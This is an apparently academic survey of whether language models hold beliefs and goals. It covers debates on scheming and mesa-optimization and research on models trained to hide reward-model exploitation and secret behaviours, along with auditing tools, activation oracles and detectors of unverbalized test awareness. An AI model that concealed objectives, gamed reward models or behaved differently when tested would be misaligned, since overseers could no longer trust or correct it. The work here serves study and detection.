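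Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's probability estimates depend on the reasoning that precedes them. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five separate times without giving a number, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. If the answers cluster around 0.3 after one piece of reasoning and around 0.6 after another, the two instances of the model have come to differ. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which reasoning came before them. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than answers given after the same reasoning as the decisions.

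So the base model determines part of the belief and the conversation the rest. The conversation's part is stored in an unusual way, as written reasoning that the model processes again before each answer. Anyone can read this reasoning, as they could read a forgetful person's notebook, but it may not include everything that influenced the number.

The philosopher Grace Helton's argument would rule out beliefs in the base model. On her view, someone has a belief only if she ought to revise it when she meets strong evidence against it, and she ought to revise it only if she can. A model's weights don't change while people use it, so nothing stored in them can respond to what a user shows it. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model does adjust within a conversation, which would let it have occurrent beliefs even if the lasting representations in its weights don't qualify. If Helton is right,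 the closest thing in a model to a stored belief is not a belief. But a sleeping person can't revise her opinions, and her standing beliefs still count because they will be open to evidence when she wakes. One could argue that what the weights contribute to a conversation likewise becomes open to evidence once the conversation starts.

Personas also make it harder to tell what a model believes, because a model told to play a doctor and then a conspiracy theorist may give opposite answers about vaccines. Wilder asks whether such a model is a platform that simulates several believers or a single believer beneath its roles. Shevlin observes that comparing models to actors already assumes someone doing the acting. An actor playing Macbeth doesn't believe in the witches, and one can find that out by talking to him after the performance. There is no obvious way to talk to a model out of role, since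 its ordinary helpful manner is also a product of training and may be one more role.

Researchers could also put the sixteen questions to personas. They would infer *z* from the doctor's answers and use it to predict the conspiracy theorist's decisions. If the predictions succeeded within each role but failed across roles, an interpretationist should count two believers. A representationalist would ask whether both roles drew on the same internal record of the facts about vaccines, with one role overriding it before answering.

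## 2019 to 2026: whether trained systems contain goals

A utility function fitted to a model's choices describes what the model tends to prefer, but it doesn't show that anything inside the model represents the outcome it works towards. AI safety researchers have argued about such inner goals since 2019, because a system with an unwanted goal might behave well during testing and pursue that goal later. *Goal realism* is the view that an inner goal explains the system's behaviour, while *goal reductionism* is the view that talk of goals only summarises patterns in that behaviour. Fodor and Dennett had the same disagreement about beliefs.

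### Searching for a high score

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition concerns how a system works, not what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

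Training is also a search, for weights that score well on the developers' objective. Hubinger and colleagues asked what would happen if training produced a network that itself searches, using an inner objective that nobody specified. In their example, developers reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to pursue doors or to pursue red things. Both objectives produce the same behaviour until the agent enters a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

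Hubinger and colleagues distinguish this inner objective from the *behavioural objective*, which is what an ideal observer would infer from everything the system does. Dennett's chess program shows how the two can differ. If it searches for moves that give its pieces more squares to reach, the number of reachable squares is its inner objective. An observer would also notice that it tries to get its queen out early, but the inner objective includes nothing about the queen. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will pursue something coherent, though they admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

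### The goal slot

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) notes that many discussions of AI assume more than search. They also divide a system into a "goal slot" and an engine that uses the system's knowledge and planning skills to pursue whatever is in the slot. On this picture, if someone replaced the goal in the slot, the engine would pursue the new one without any other change.

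An experimenter looking for a goal inside a delivery robot might find a slot, a temporary plan or a general tendency. A stored address would be a slot if changing it made the robot plan a new route, avoid different roadworks and charge its battery for the new distance. A temporary plan, such as turning left at the next junction, would be made for one trip and then discarded. An engineer could turn a tendency to drive cautiously up or down, but that would not give the robot a destination.

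Carlsmith doubts that people have goal slots. He thinks that no tiny change to the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family would make him devoted to the distant future. He also compares two equally able workers on a factory farm. Fred enjoys the work, while Bob hates factory farming and works there to give his wages to animal charities. Bob will probably do the job worse, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. A goal in a slot would determine what Bob worked for without affecting how well he worked.

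Yet people and language models can both take on almost any task described to them. The prompt works much like a slot, since changing "Oslo" to "Rome" in a request for a flight redirects what the model does next. But the prompt is outside the weights, and anyone can read it. The two sides dispute whether training also leaves a standing goal in the weights that operates whatever the prompt asks for.

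### The case for goal reductionism

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) set out the reductionist case in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay about *scheming*. Scheming means behaving well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. Some researchers had argued that training will probably produce a schemer, because many more goals lead to scheming than to sincere good behaviour. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks can't learn to add. Almost none of the functions that fit 992 training sums get most other sums right, but a network trained on 992 sums does generalise to new ones.

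Belrose and Pope argue that a network learns many rules of thumb that different situations trigger, and that people may then find it convenient to describe the result as pursuing a goal. They deny that goals are a special case, in which training fixes a goal first and the behaviour follows from it.

They argue that a separate goal slot would be hard to learn. A system that could pursue any goal would have to keep a lot of information that is useless for its current one, whereas a specialised system can drop that information and take shortcuts. Engineers also usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained parts.

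The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that training a system as a whole doesn't prevent it from developing distinct parts. Evolution selects whole organisms, yet they have hearts and livers. Wentworth also argued that one general method for solving problems can be more compact than separate rules for thousands of problems, so varied training might favour it. But he doubted that this was true of the networks of 2024.

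### The hospital planner

Even a system that searches for a high score may not pursue what the score is supposed to measure. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital that asks a language model for *N* plans for an operation. A classifier trained on past cases estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

Some invented numbers show how this could go wrong. Suppose the classifier puts the risk at 2% for ordinary operations and 1% for unusually careful ones, which make up a fifth of the proposals. One proposal in 10,000 tells the staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate, and the classifier puts its risk at 0.1%. The chance that this plan is among the *N* proposals is

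$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^N,$$

which is 0.1% for ten proposals and more than 99.99% for 100,000. With ten proposals, the system will usually recommend a careful operation. With 100,000, it will almost certainly recommend endless cleaning, which would bring plenty of lawsuits. The inner score is the same in both cases, but "avoids lawsuits" is a poor description of what the system does with it. Belrose and Pope add that more searching wouldn't lead the system to blackmail the administrators either, because a classifier trained on ordinary hospital plans has no reason to give blackmail an extreme score.

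This is a good argument against naming a system's goal after the label on one of its parts, but a weaker one against slots, because the planner has a slot. If an engineer replaced the lawsuit classifier with one that estimates cost, the same machinery would start picking cheap plans. The score also explains the endless cleaning, which would surprise someone who had seen the planner choose only from ten proposals at a time.

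### The frog and the fly

Belrose and Pope also deny that goals have exact contents, using an example from Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but the small black dots around it are usually flies, so a frog that aimed at dots would catch just as many. Fodor was sure there must be a fact about which the frog is after, and he concluded that the theory of natural selection was in trouble because selection couldn't determine which. Belrose and Pope agree with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg that there is no such exact fact. In their view, evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and the same is true of training.

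Safety researchers worry mostly about unlikely situations. In a 2022 study, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training episodes corrected this. So "coin" and "right-hand end" were different contents, and a simple test could tell them apart. A frog that snaps at a black pellet is harder to interpret, since it may be after dots or may have mistaken the pellet for a fly. If it learned to leave pellets alone after swallowing a few, that would suggest it was after flies. Some differences in content may not show up in any realistic situation, but those hardly matter to someone who wants to know what the system will do.

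### Whether a pattern is enough

In 2024, Wentworth thought Belrose and Pope's conclusion was probably about right for language models and wrong for humans, although he found their arguments too confused to support it much in either case. Agents built from language models still worked poorly then but are far more capable now, so his view of language models may be out of date. Chater would dispute his view of humans, and so might Carlsmith, who places people somewhere between having a clean goal slot and being a tangle of impulses.

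Carlsmith makes a more basic objection to finding reductionism reassuring. He argues that messy goals are compatible with the usual worries about AI systems seeking power, as humans demonstrate. A man might chase money for decades out of envy, habit and fear, and his business rivals should still expect him to continue. Belrose and Pope themselves say that an AI's goals are easy to predict from the behaviour in its training data, though they concede that nobody knows which of several conflicting patterns the AI will follow in unfamiliar situations.

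If reductionism is true, it undermines the argument that counts possible goals, but it doesn't show that a system is safe. It makes more difference to someone trying to read the system, who would have to piece the goal together from a jumble of tendencies instead of looking it up in a slot. Belrose and Pope also argue that two systems have different goals only if they would behave differently in some possible situation. Even so, developers can test only a few such situations, and an inner measurement might tell them about some of the others.

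Scheming in particular may require something more organized than a jumble. Carlsmith points out that a schemer's good behaviour has to depend on a calculation that behaving well now will benefit the schemer later, rather than on mere habit, and has to stop when the calculation changes.

### Planned rhymes

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found a target inside the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku and changed it. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Activations for "rabbit" and "habit" had appeared at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activations there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

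They also inserted activations for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break of 25 other poems, and the next line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. The model usually wrote a sensible line around it. For example, after a line about moonlight, "green" produced a line about a meadow. This is like changing the robot's address, because the rest of the system adjusted to the new target. But the target is a plan for only one line, and the researchers found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined.

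Many other models don't seem to plan in this way. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights, on rhyming couplets. In the larger models, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model it had almost no effect, even where the probes had worked well. When producing the rhyme, those models used the last word of the first line, such as "fright", rather than the information at the line break.

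Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five of the components that carry information between words. Their main comparison used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. The comparison measured only whether the rhyme changed, so it doesn't show that the model wrote the earlier words of the line to lead up to the rhyme.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if the same inner representation helps cause both the planned word and something earlier that prepares for it. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". Some models passed this simple test, and removing the representation changed what they wrote. When writing couplets, models often settled on a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. *What's the plan?* found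 that steering could change both rhymes and the answers to questions in many models. This shows that an inner state can influence a later word, but not that the same state also helps cause the earlier text that prepares for it.

### A model trained to hide its objective

A rhyme is a very short-lived goal. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tried to give a model a lasting one, then asked four teams to investigate the model. The goal concerned *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers wrote documents describing about fifty invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model to exploit most of these flaws and to conceal this.

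The model also began to exploit flaws it had read about but never practised exploiting, and new ones that the researchers described in a prompt. It behaved as if it wanted high scores, and new information about how to get them changed what it did. This fits the everyday law Churchland discussed, that people do what they believe will get them what they want, and a collection of habits wouldn't explain it.

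The model had learned secrecy only in its role as an assistant, and some of the methods for investigating it relied on this. When investigators had it write the user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the flaws. The figure rose to 11.4% when they had it continue a third-person description of an assistant that behaved strangely.

Anthropic researchers also examined the model's internals with a method related to the sparse autoencoder. A feature for the invented flaws was active in all 100 test conversations, whatever the topic, but in only one of 100 when they removed the conversation format from the same text. One of the invented flaws favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the feature and related ones cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

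The chocolate case was more complicated. When a user asked for the best ingredient for soup, the model said "chocolate" mainly because of a separate pathway that any talk of recipes activated. It had apparently learned both a general objective and a habit, a mixture Carlsmith calls messy. The experiment comes closer to finding a standing goal than the work on rhymes does, but it doesn't establish that the model has a slot for goals. That would require replacing the features for pleasing reward models with features for pleasing, say, schoolteachers, and seeing the model start to exploit what it knew about teachers' preferences.

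Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. It too exploited flaws that they had left out of that stage of training. They trained it more thoroughly to conceal this, and afterwards having it write the user's messages or a third-person account revealed almost nothing. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature that became active both when the model exploited quite different flaws and when it read the documents describing them. But the feature also responded to chemistry and machine learning, and they didn't test the effect of changing it. The feature is a useful clue for an investigator, but it is weaker evidence of a goal than Anthropic's suppression experiment.

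### Auditing fifty-six models

An audit of one model can't show which methods work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being loyal to a country. They trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half on documents that described it, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model repeatedly with different tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each attempt.

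| What the agent could use | Attempts with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that wrote many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed activations helped somewhat with some models trained on documents, but helped little with models trained on demonstrations. Sparse autoencoders helped little with either. These results were partly due to the investigating agent, which sometimes failed to use a tool or to draw the right conclusion from what it found, so a more capable agent might learn more from the same measurements.

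Models trained on documents were the easiest to expose, and the agent succeeded in more than 80% of attempts with the best tool. Those models had learned a description of their own behaviour, which the right prompt could elicit. A model trained on demonstrations may learn the same behaviour with less of a description to recover. In either case, a correct guess identifies a tendency from the outside, but doesn't show whether a model that favours one country has an inner goal of helping it or many separate habits that happen to benefit it.

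### Directions for character

Researchers can also change a model's general manner by pushing its activations in a particular direction. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, including consultants, pirates and ghosts, and recorded the average activations for each. In all three models, the roles differed mainly along a scale from fantastical characters to professional ones, and the model's ordinary helpful manner was close to the professional end.

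Pushing a model away from that end made it more willing to say it was someone else, and pushing further often made it talk like a mystic. Some conversations had a similar effect without any intervention. In one, with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted from its usual manner and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range reduced such behaviour. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" a model to its usual character. A position on this scale indicates how much a model generally behaves like an assistant, but not what it is trying to bring about.

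*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared this kind of steering with telling a model how to behave. Steering scored slightly higher for personality traits (91 out of 100 against 88) but far lower for impersonating people such as Marie Curie (51 against 89). The steered models also strayed from the question much more often. If steering had replaced the contents of a goal slot, the rest of the system should have worked as well as before.

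Traits don't seem to be separate items either. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that the directions for the five standard personality traits overlap. For example, extraversion and openness point in fairly similar directions, while agreeableness and neuroticism point in partly opposite ones. In the four-weight memory, an engineer could remove one fact without changing the others because the cues were at right angles. Forcing the personality directions to be at right angles made steering much less effective.

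The strongest effects of this kind come from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced this partly to a single feature that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. The researchers called it a "toxic persona" because it seemed to represent a character with a consistent set of traits rather than a single trait.

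Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Turning up a single feature made well-behaved models give harmful answers up to 62% of the time, and steering could return badly behaved models almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the features' origin, they found many stories about villains and domination.

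A character of this kind resembles a slot in one way, because changing it puts the same knowledge and language skills to a different use. But villains want many things, some of which conflict. A steered model may give a user dangerous advice because villains talk that way, without trying to harm the user. To show that the model had a goal, researchers would have to predict which harm it would work towards, then block the obvious route and see whether it found another.

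## 2024 to 2026: programs that report a model's inner states in words

A truth probe scores a sentence that someone else has chosen. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposed a harder task, which he calls *thought logging*. Researchers would build a second system that takes in facts about an AI's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, and writes down the AI's propositional attitudes as they come and go.

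### What a thought log would contain

Chalmers's sample log follows a chess program through one move. The program has the goal of winning and assigns a *credence* (degree of confidence) of 0.8 to the claim that moving its queen to f8 will win, so it adopts the goal of making that move and makes it. A list of active concepts would not be enough to identify a system's goals, because "kill" and "humans" could be part of a plan to kill people or a rule against it.

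David Lewis suggested a similar format in 1974 for an imaginary man called Karl, with entries for what Karl believes or desires, how strongly, and when. Lewis's interpreter knew every physical fact about Karl, much as researchers can know nearly every fact about a language model's computation.

No log could be complete, because someone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and any other sentence could replace the one about the moon. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only occurrent attitudes, logging only the most important attitudes, or letting the user search for attitudes of a certain sort. A log of occurrent attitudes would leave out standing beliefs, which he locates in a network's weights. He also counts a thermostat as representing one temperature and aiming at another, so that researchers can start logging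 before anyone decides whether machines have minds.

He found no existing method adequate. Probes can sometimes recover whole propositions. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and others recovered the proposition that Greg lives in Italy by using one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to match them. But such probes need labelled examples, and it is unclear how researchers would label goals. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, and some of their features may not represent concepts at all. A feature that is active when a model flatters someone may reflect a habit of flattery rather than a thought about it. The reasoning that some models write out before answering is already in sentences, but it omits a great deal and often misstates why the model gave its answer.

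### Training one model to read another

The programs that come closest to a thought log are language models that take activations as input. Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced the method, *LatentQA*, in 2024. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, an off-the-shelf language model first writes an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, along with a question about it and the right answer. The researchers run the target model on the instruction and record its activations. They then train another model, the reader, to answer the question from those activations. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the code and trained model its developers released. Other groups have trained working readers on the same data, so the method doesn't depend on that release.

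Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained more versatile readers. An *activation oracle* starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each recorded activation, followed by a question in ordinary English. At each placeholder, the researchers add the recorded activation *v* to the oracle's own hidden state *h* in an early layer:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

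The double bars stand for a vector's length, so the formula scales every recorded activation to the length of *h* before adding it. The oracle then runs as it would on any other prompt.

The oracle's training examples, about a million in all, came from three sources. Some were LatentQA questions, such as what tone the assistant takes. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the passage that produced the activations. Researchers can make any number of examples of this last kind, because the answers are already in the text.

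### Tests with known answers

To test an oracle, researchers need a model whose hidden information they already know. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of the model Gemma, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Guessing the same one of the 20 words every time would score 5%, so the oracle clearly detected some information about the word, though it usually failed to name it.

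In another test, Llama had learned to obey coded instructions without revealing them. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Having a model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is" also worked well and needed no activations. The oracles matched or beat the best method of this kind on two of three secret-keeping tasks.

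Another test came closer to measuring standing belief. The researchers taught models six facts about each of 100 invented people, using 500 biographies and interviews per person. They then gave a model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for her favourite food. Oracles for three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. The figure for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%. Since the prompt didn't mention food, a correct answer had to come from what training had put into the weights.

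The openly available models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. The gap may exist because a model doesn't retrieve Maria's favourite food until a question calls for it, in which case the activations for her name would contain little about it. The models also did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so they may have learned those facts only partly.

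*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes four improvements: better conversational training data, activations from several layers and positions, text that the target model wrote itself, and a stronger injected signal.

### Reading without a question

An oracle answers only what someone thinks to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their system has two parts, both made from copies of the target model. A *verbalizer* writes a short description of an activation, and a *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the recovery more accurate, which the researchers measure as

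$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activation. Guessing the average every time would score 0, and perfect recovery would score 1. Their trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true, or even being in English. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting far from the style of those summaries.

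The method helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the model replied, and even before the word "vodka", the most likely clue in the message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language, and they later found such data. It is hard to think of a question to an oracle that would have led them to suspect this.

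### Where the answer comes from

This kind of reader is also a language model, so it can give a plausible answer that doesn't come from the target's state. It might recover the target's input text from the activations and answer from that, or it might rely on its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for both in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*

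Li and colleagues first tested whether questions used in earlier research could be answered without the target model's activations. These questions asked, for example, which currency a country uses, after the target had read a text mentioning the country. A reader based on Llama and trained on LatentQA's data answered 64% correctly from activations, and an ordinary copy of Llama given only the text did equally well. With Ministral, the model given only the text scored 68%, compared with 61% for the reader. Li and colleagues also trained a program to reconstruct the text from the activations, and a model given these reconstructions matched the reader on most of the questions. Success on such tests therefore doesn't show that a reader has learned anything about the target beyond the text the target was reading.

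They then taught the target facts about invented people, as Karvonen and colleagues later did, and varied who knew what.

| What the target had learned | What the reader had learned | Country correct | Favourite food correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that suit the people's names | Nothing about them | 72% | 19% |
| The same facts, shuffled between people | Nothing about them | 3% | 3% |
| Made-up countries and foods | Nothing about them | 0% | 0% |
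| Nothing about the people | Made-up countries and foods | 12% | 45% |

The reader did well on countries only when it could guess them from the names. The last row is the strongest evidence against the reader, because the target had no information about these people, so an accurate reader would have had nothing to report. Each question in that experiment had at most ten possible answers, so some of the reader's answers may have been correct by chance, but those wouldn't be readings of the target either.

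Karvonen and colleagues used shuffled facts in their own test, so names that suggest the answer can't explain their results of 14% and 35%. Their oracles do extract something, but at 14%, about six answers in seven are wrong. The researchers also report that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. Someone using it on a model with unknown secrets couldn't tell which answers to trust.

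An oracle's answer can also come from the wording of the question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to judge whether a model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. It used both orders of the two words in the question, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last. This corrects for word order, but the question still presupposes that the model has a belief about which it is in.

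An activation can also contain information that a reader fails to report. In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, researchers inserted activations from a scientific document into an untrained reader. When they asked for the document's topic, the reader replied that the document was empty. When they prompted it to continue an abstract instead, its output included some information about the topic. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) makes this distinction between what an activation represents and what an oracle can put into words.

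### Descriptions that work without being true

The autoencoders also produce made-up claims, even though they are given no question to build an answer around. For a text about Korean historical records, one description cited a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Researchers can check claims about a text against the text itself, but they have no such check for claims about what the model is thinking, which is what they most want to know.

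The researchers also checked whether the two parts of the system were using a private code. When they paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French, or shuffled their paragraphs, the reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely on what the words mean. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this doesn't make the descriptions true. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half. If so, replacing the second half with a false account of the state's purpose might barely change the reconstruction score.

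An experiment by Chalnev, cited in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), suggests the same thing. Descriptions from a similar system could be used to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A description can therefore identify an activation without describing what it contains.

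Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, devised a test that a reader can't pass just by recovering the text. They asked the model Qwen3-8B to judge the native language of an essay's writer, the age of a blogger, or the period of a book. Qwen did better when it saw descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it saw the text, under almost all of the 32 wordings tested. This is the best evidence so far that such descriptions can bring out something a model registers but doesn't report. But the verbalizer may instead have learned in training to comment on period and style, and may be making judgments of its own. Training a similar system on text instead of activations would help to settle which explanation is right.

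Bazzani and Mossing also cut the number of false claims by having another model reward checkable truths and penalise checkable falsehoods near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Longer training did not generally improve the descriptions. Descriptions of the methods behind a model's mathematical answers got better at first and then worse, while reconstruction kept improving.

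### Editing the description

Researchers can test a description by intervening on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of Claude Opus 4.6's state after the line about a man grabbing a carrot and changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

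In another experiment, the researchers asked the model for an odd number while its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. When the researchers edited the program's description of the model's inner state so that even numbers brought a penalty, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. They concluded that the description had captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state might equally be a representation of the instructions, or a leaning towards a particular output. Their objection seems right, because the formula was in the prompt and a model can follow a rule without believing anything about rewards. The model's behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the result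 through the public version of the model.

The same doubt affects the most important use of these systems so far, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random points in each of the model's responses and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 sets of test prompts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The rate rose when they steered the model towards thinking it was being tested, fell when they steered it away, and never rose when they made the prompts more realistic.

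Some inner state evidently tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that registered only how artificial a prompt looked would respond to all these changes in the same way. Researchers could distinguish the two kinds of state by giving the model an artificial-looking request that it had good reason to think was real, and a realistic one that it had good reason to think was a test.

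Descriptions are even weaker at identifying what causes a model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had a model predict whether particular changes to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including an autoencoder, gave no improvement over the transcript alone. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the effect for only 0.6% of the prompt features that did affect behaviour. Chalmers hopes for an extended log that would show the reasons behind each attitude, and these tools are far from providing one.

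The autoencoder did help AI agents audit the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. Without seeing the training data, the agents could discover that the model had learned about the flaws. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of that model, so it may have been drawing on what it had itself learned about the flaws, as Li and colleagues' readers drew on what they had learned. This might not matter to an auditor, since the knowledge originally came from the model being audited.

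### Reading changes in the weights

All these readers work from activations. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) presents a method that works from the weights. The researchers fine-tuned many copies of a model on known material. They then trained one *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, so that any of these copies with the adapter attached would answer questions such as "What topic have you been trained on?" The adapter is meant to make a copy with an unknown history describe how its weights have changed.

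This is closer to reading a standing state, because nobody has to find a prompt that activates the topic in the model. But the answer describes how the model differs from an earlier version, not everything in its weights. The altered model also still has to run to produce the answer.

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself can also help when the reporting program takes activations as input. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to hide a secret word. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models.

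### Asking the model itself

Asking a model how it reached an answer is simpler than tracing its computation, but its account can be wrong. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as taught in schools.

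The explanation was false, like the split-brain patient's story about the chicken shed, and it probably also came from general knowledge of how such things are done. The model had learned from human writing how to explain addition, but had developed its own way of adding because that helped it predict text. People can't say how they recognise a face either, but they can still say whose face they have in mind. So a model that gives a false account of its method may still be able to report the content of its states.

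*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models' reports of their inner states by first inserting known content into their activations. To get an activation pattern for text in capital letters, for example, the researchers subtracted the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capitals. They told the model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations, injected the pattern on only some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 said that it did and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials.

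Injecting a concept also makes a model more likely to write about it, so producing the right word doesn't prove that the model noticed the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up, therefore counts a report only if the model says it has noticed an injected thought before or while naming the concept. In the original experiment, the model reported the injection immediately, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. The researchers warn that other details in its reports, such as calling the thought "overly intense", may be embellishments that the prompt encouraged.

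With a detection rate of 20%, a denial is almost worthless. Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection and that the model never raises a false alarm. When it reports nothing, the chance that there was no injection is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 56\%,$$

hardly more than the 50% one would have assumed without asking.

Detecting a change and identifying it may also be separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) told models that half of the trials were controls, and concludes that their introspection is content-agnostic, meaning that it can register a change regardless of what the change is. If so, models' reports could warn researchers that something unusual is happening inside, but a thought log would also have to record what it is.

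### Whether there is only one log to write

The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* argues that even if readers became perfectly reliable, there might be no single correct log of an agent's beliefs and desires. If interpretationism is true, several incompatible sets of them may fit the agent equally well, which is the indeterminacy that Quine and Davidson described. The log's contents would then depend on the choices of whoever wrote it.

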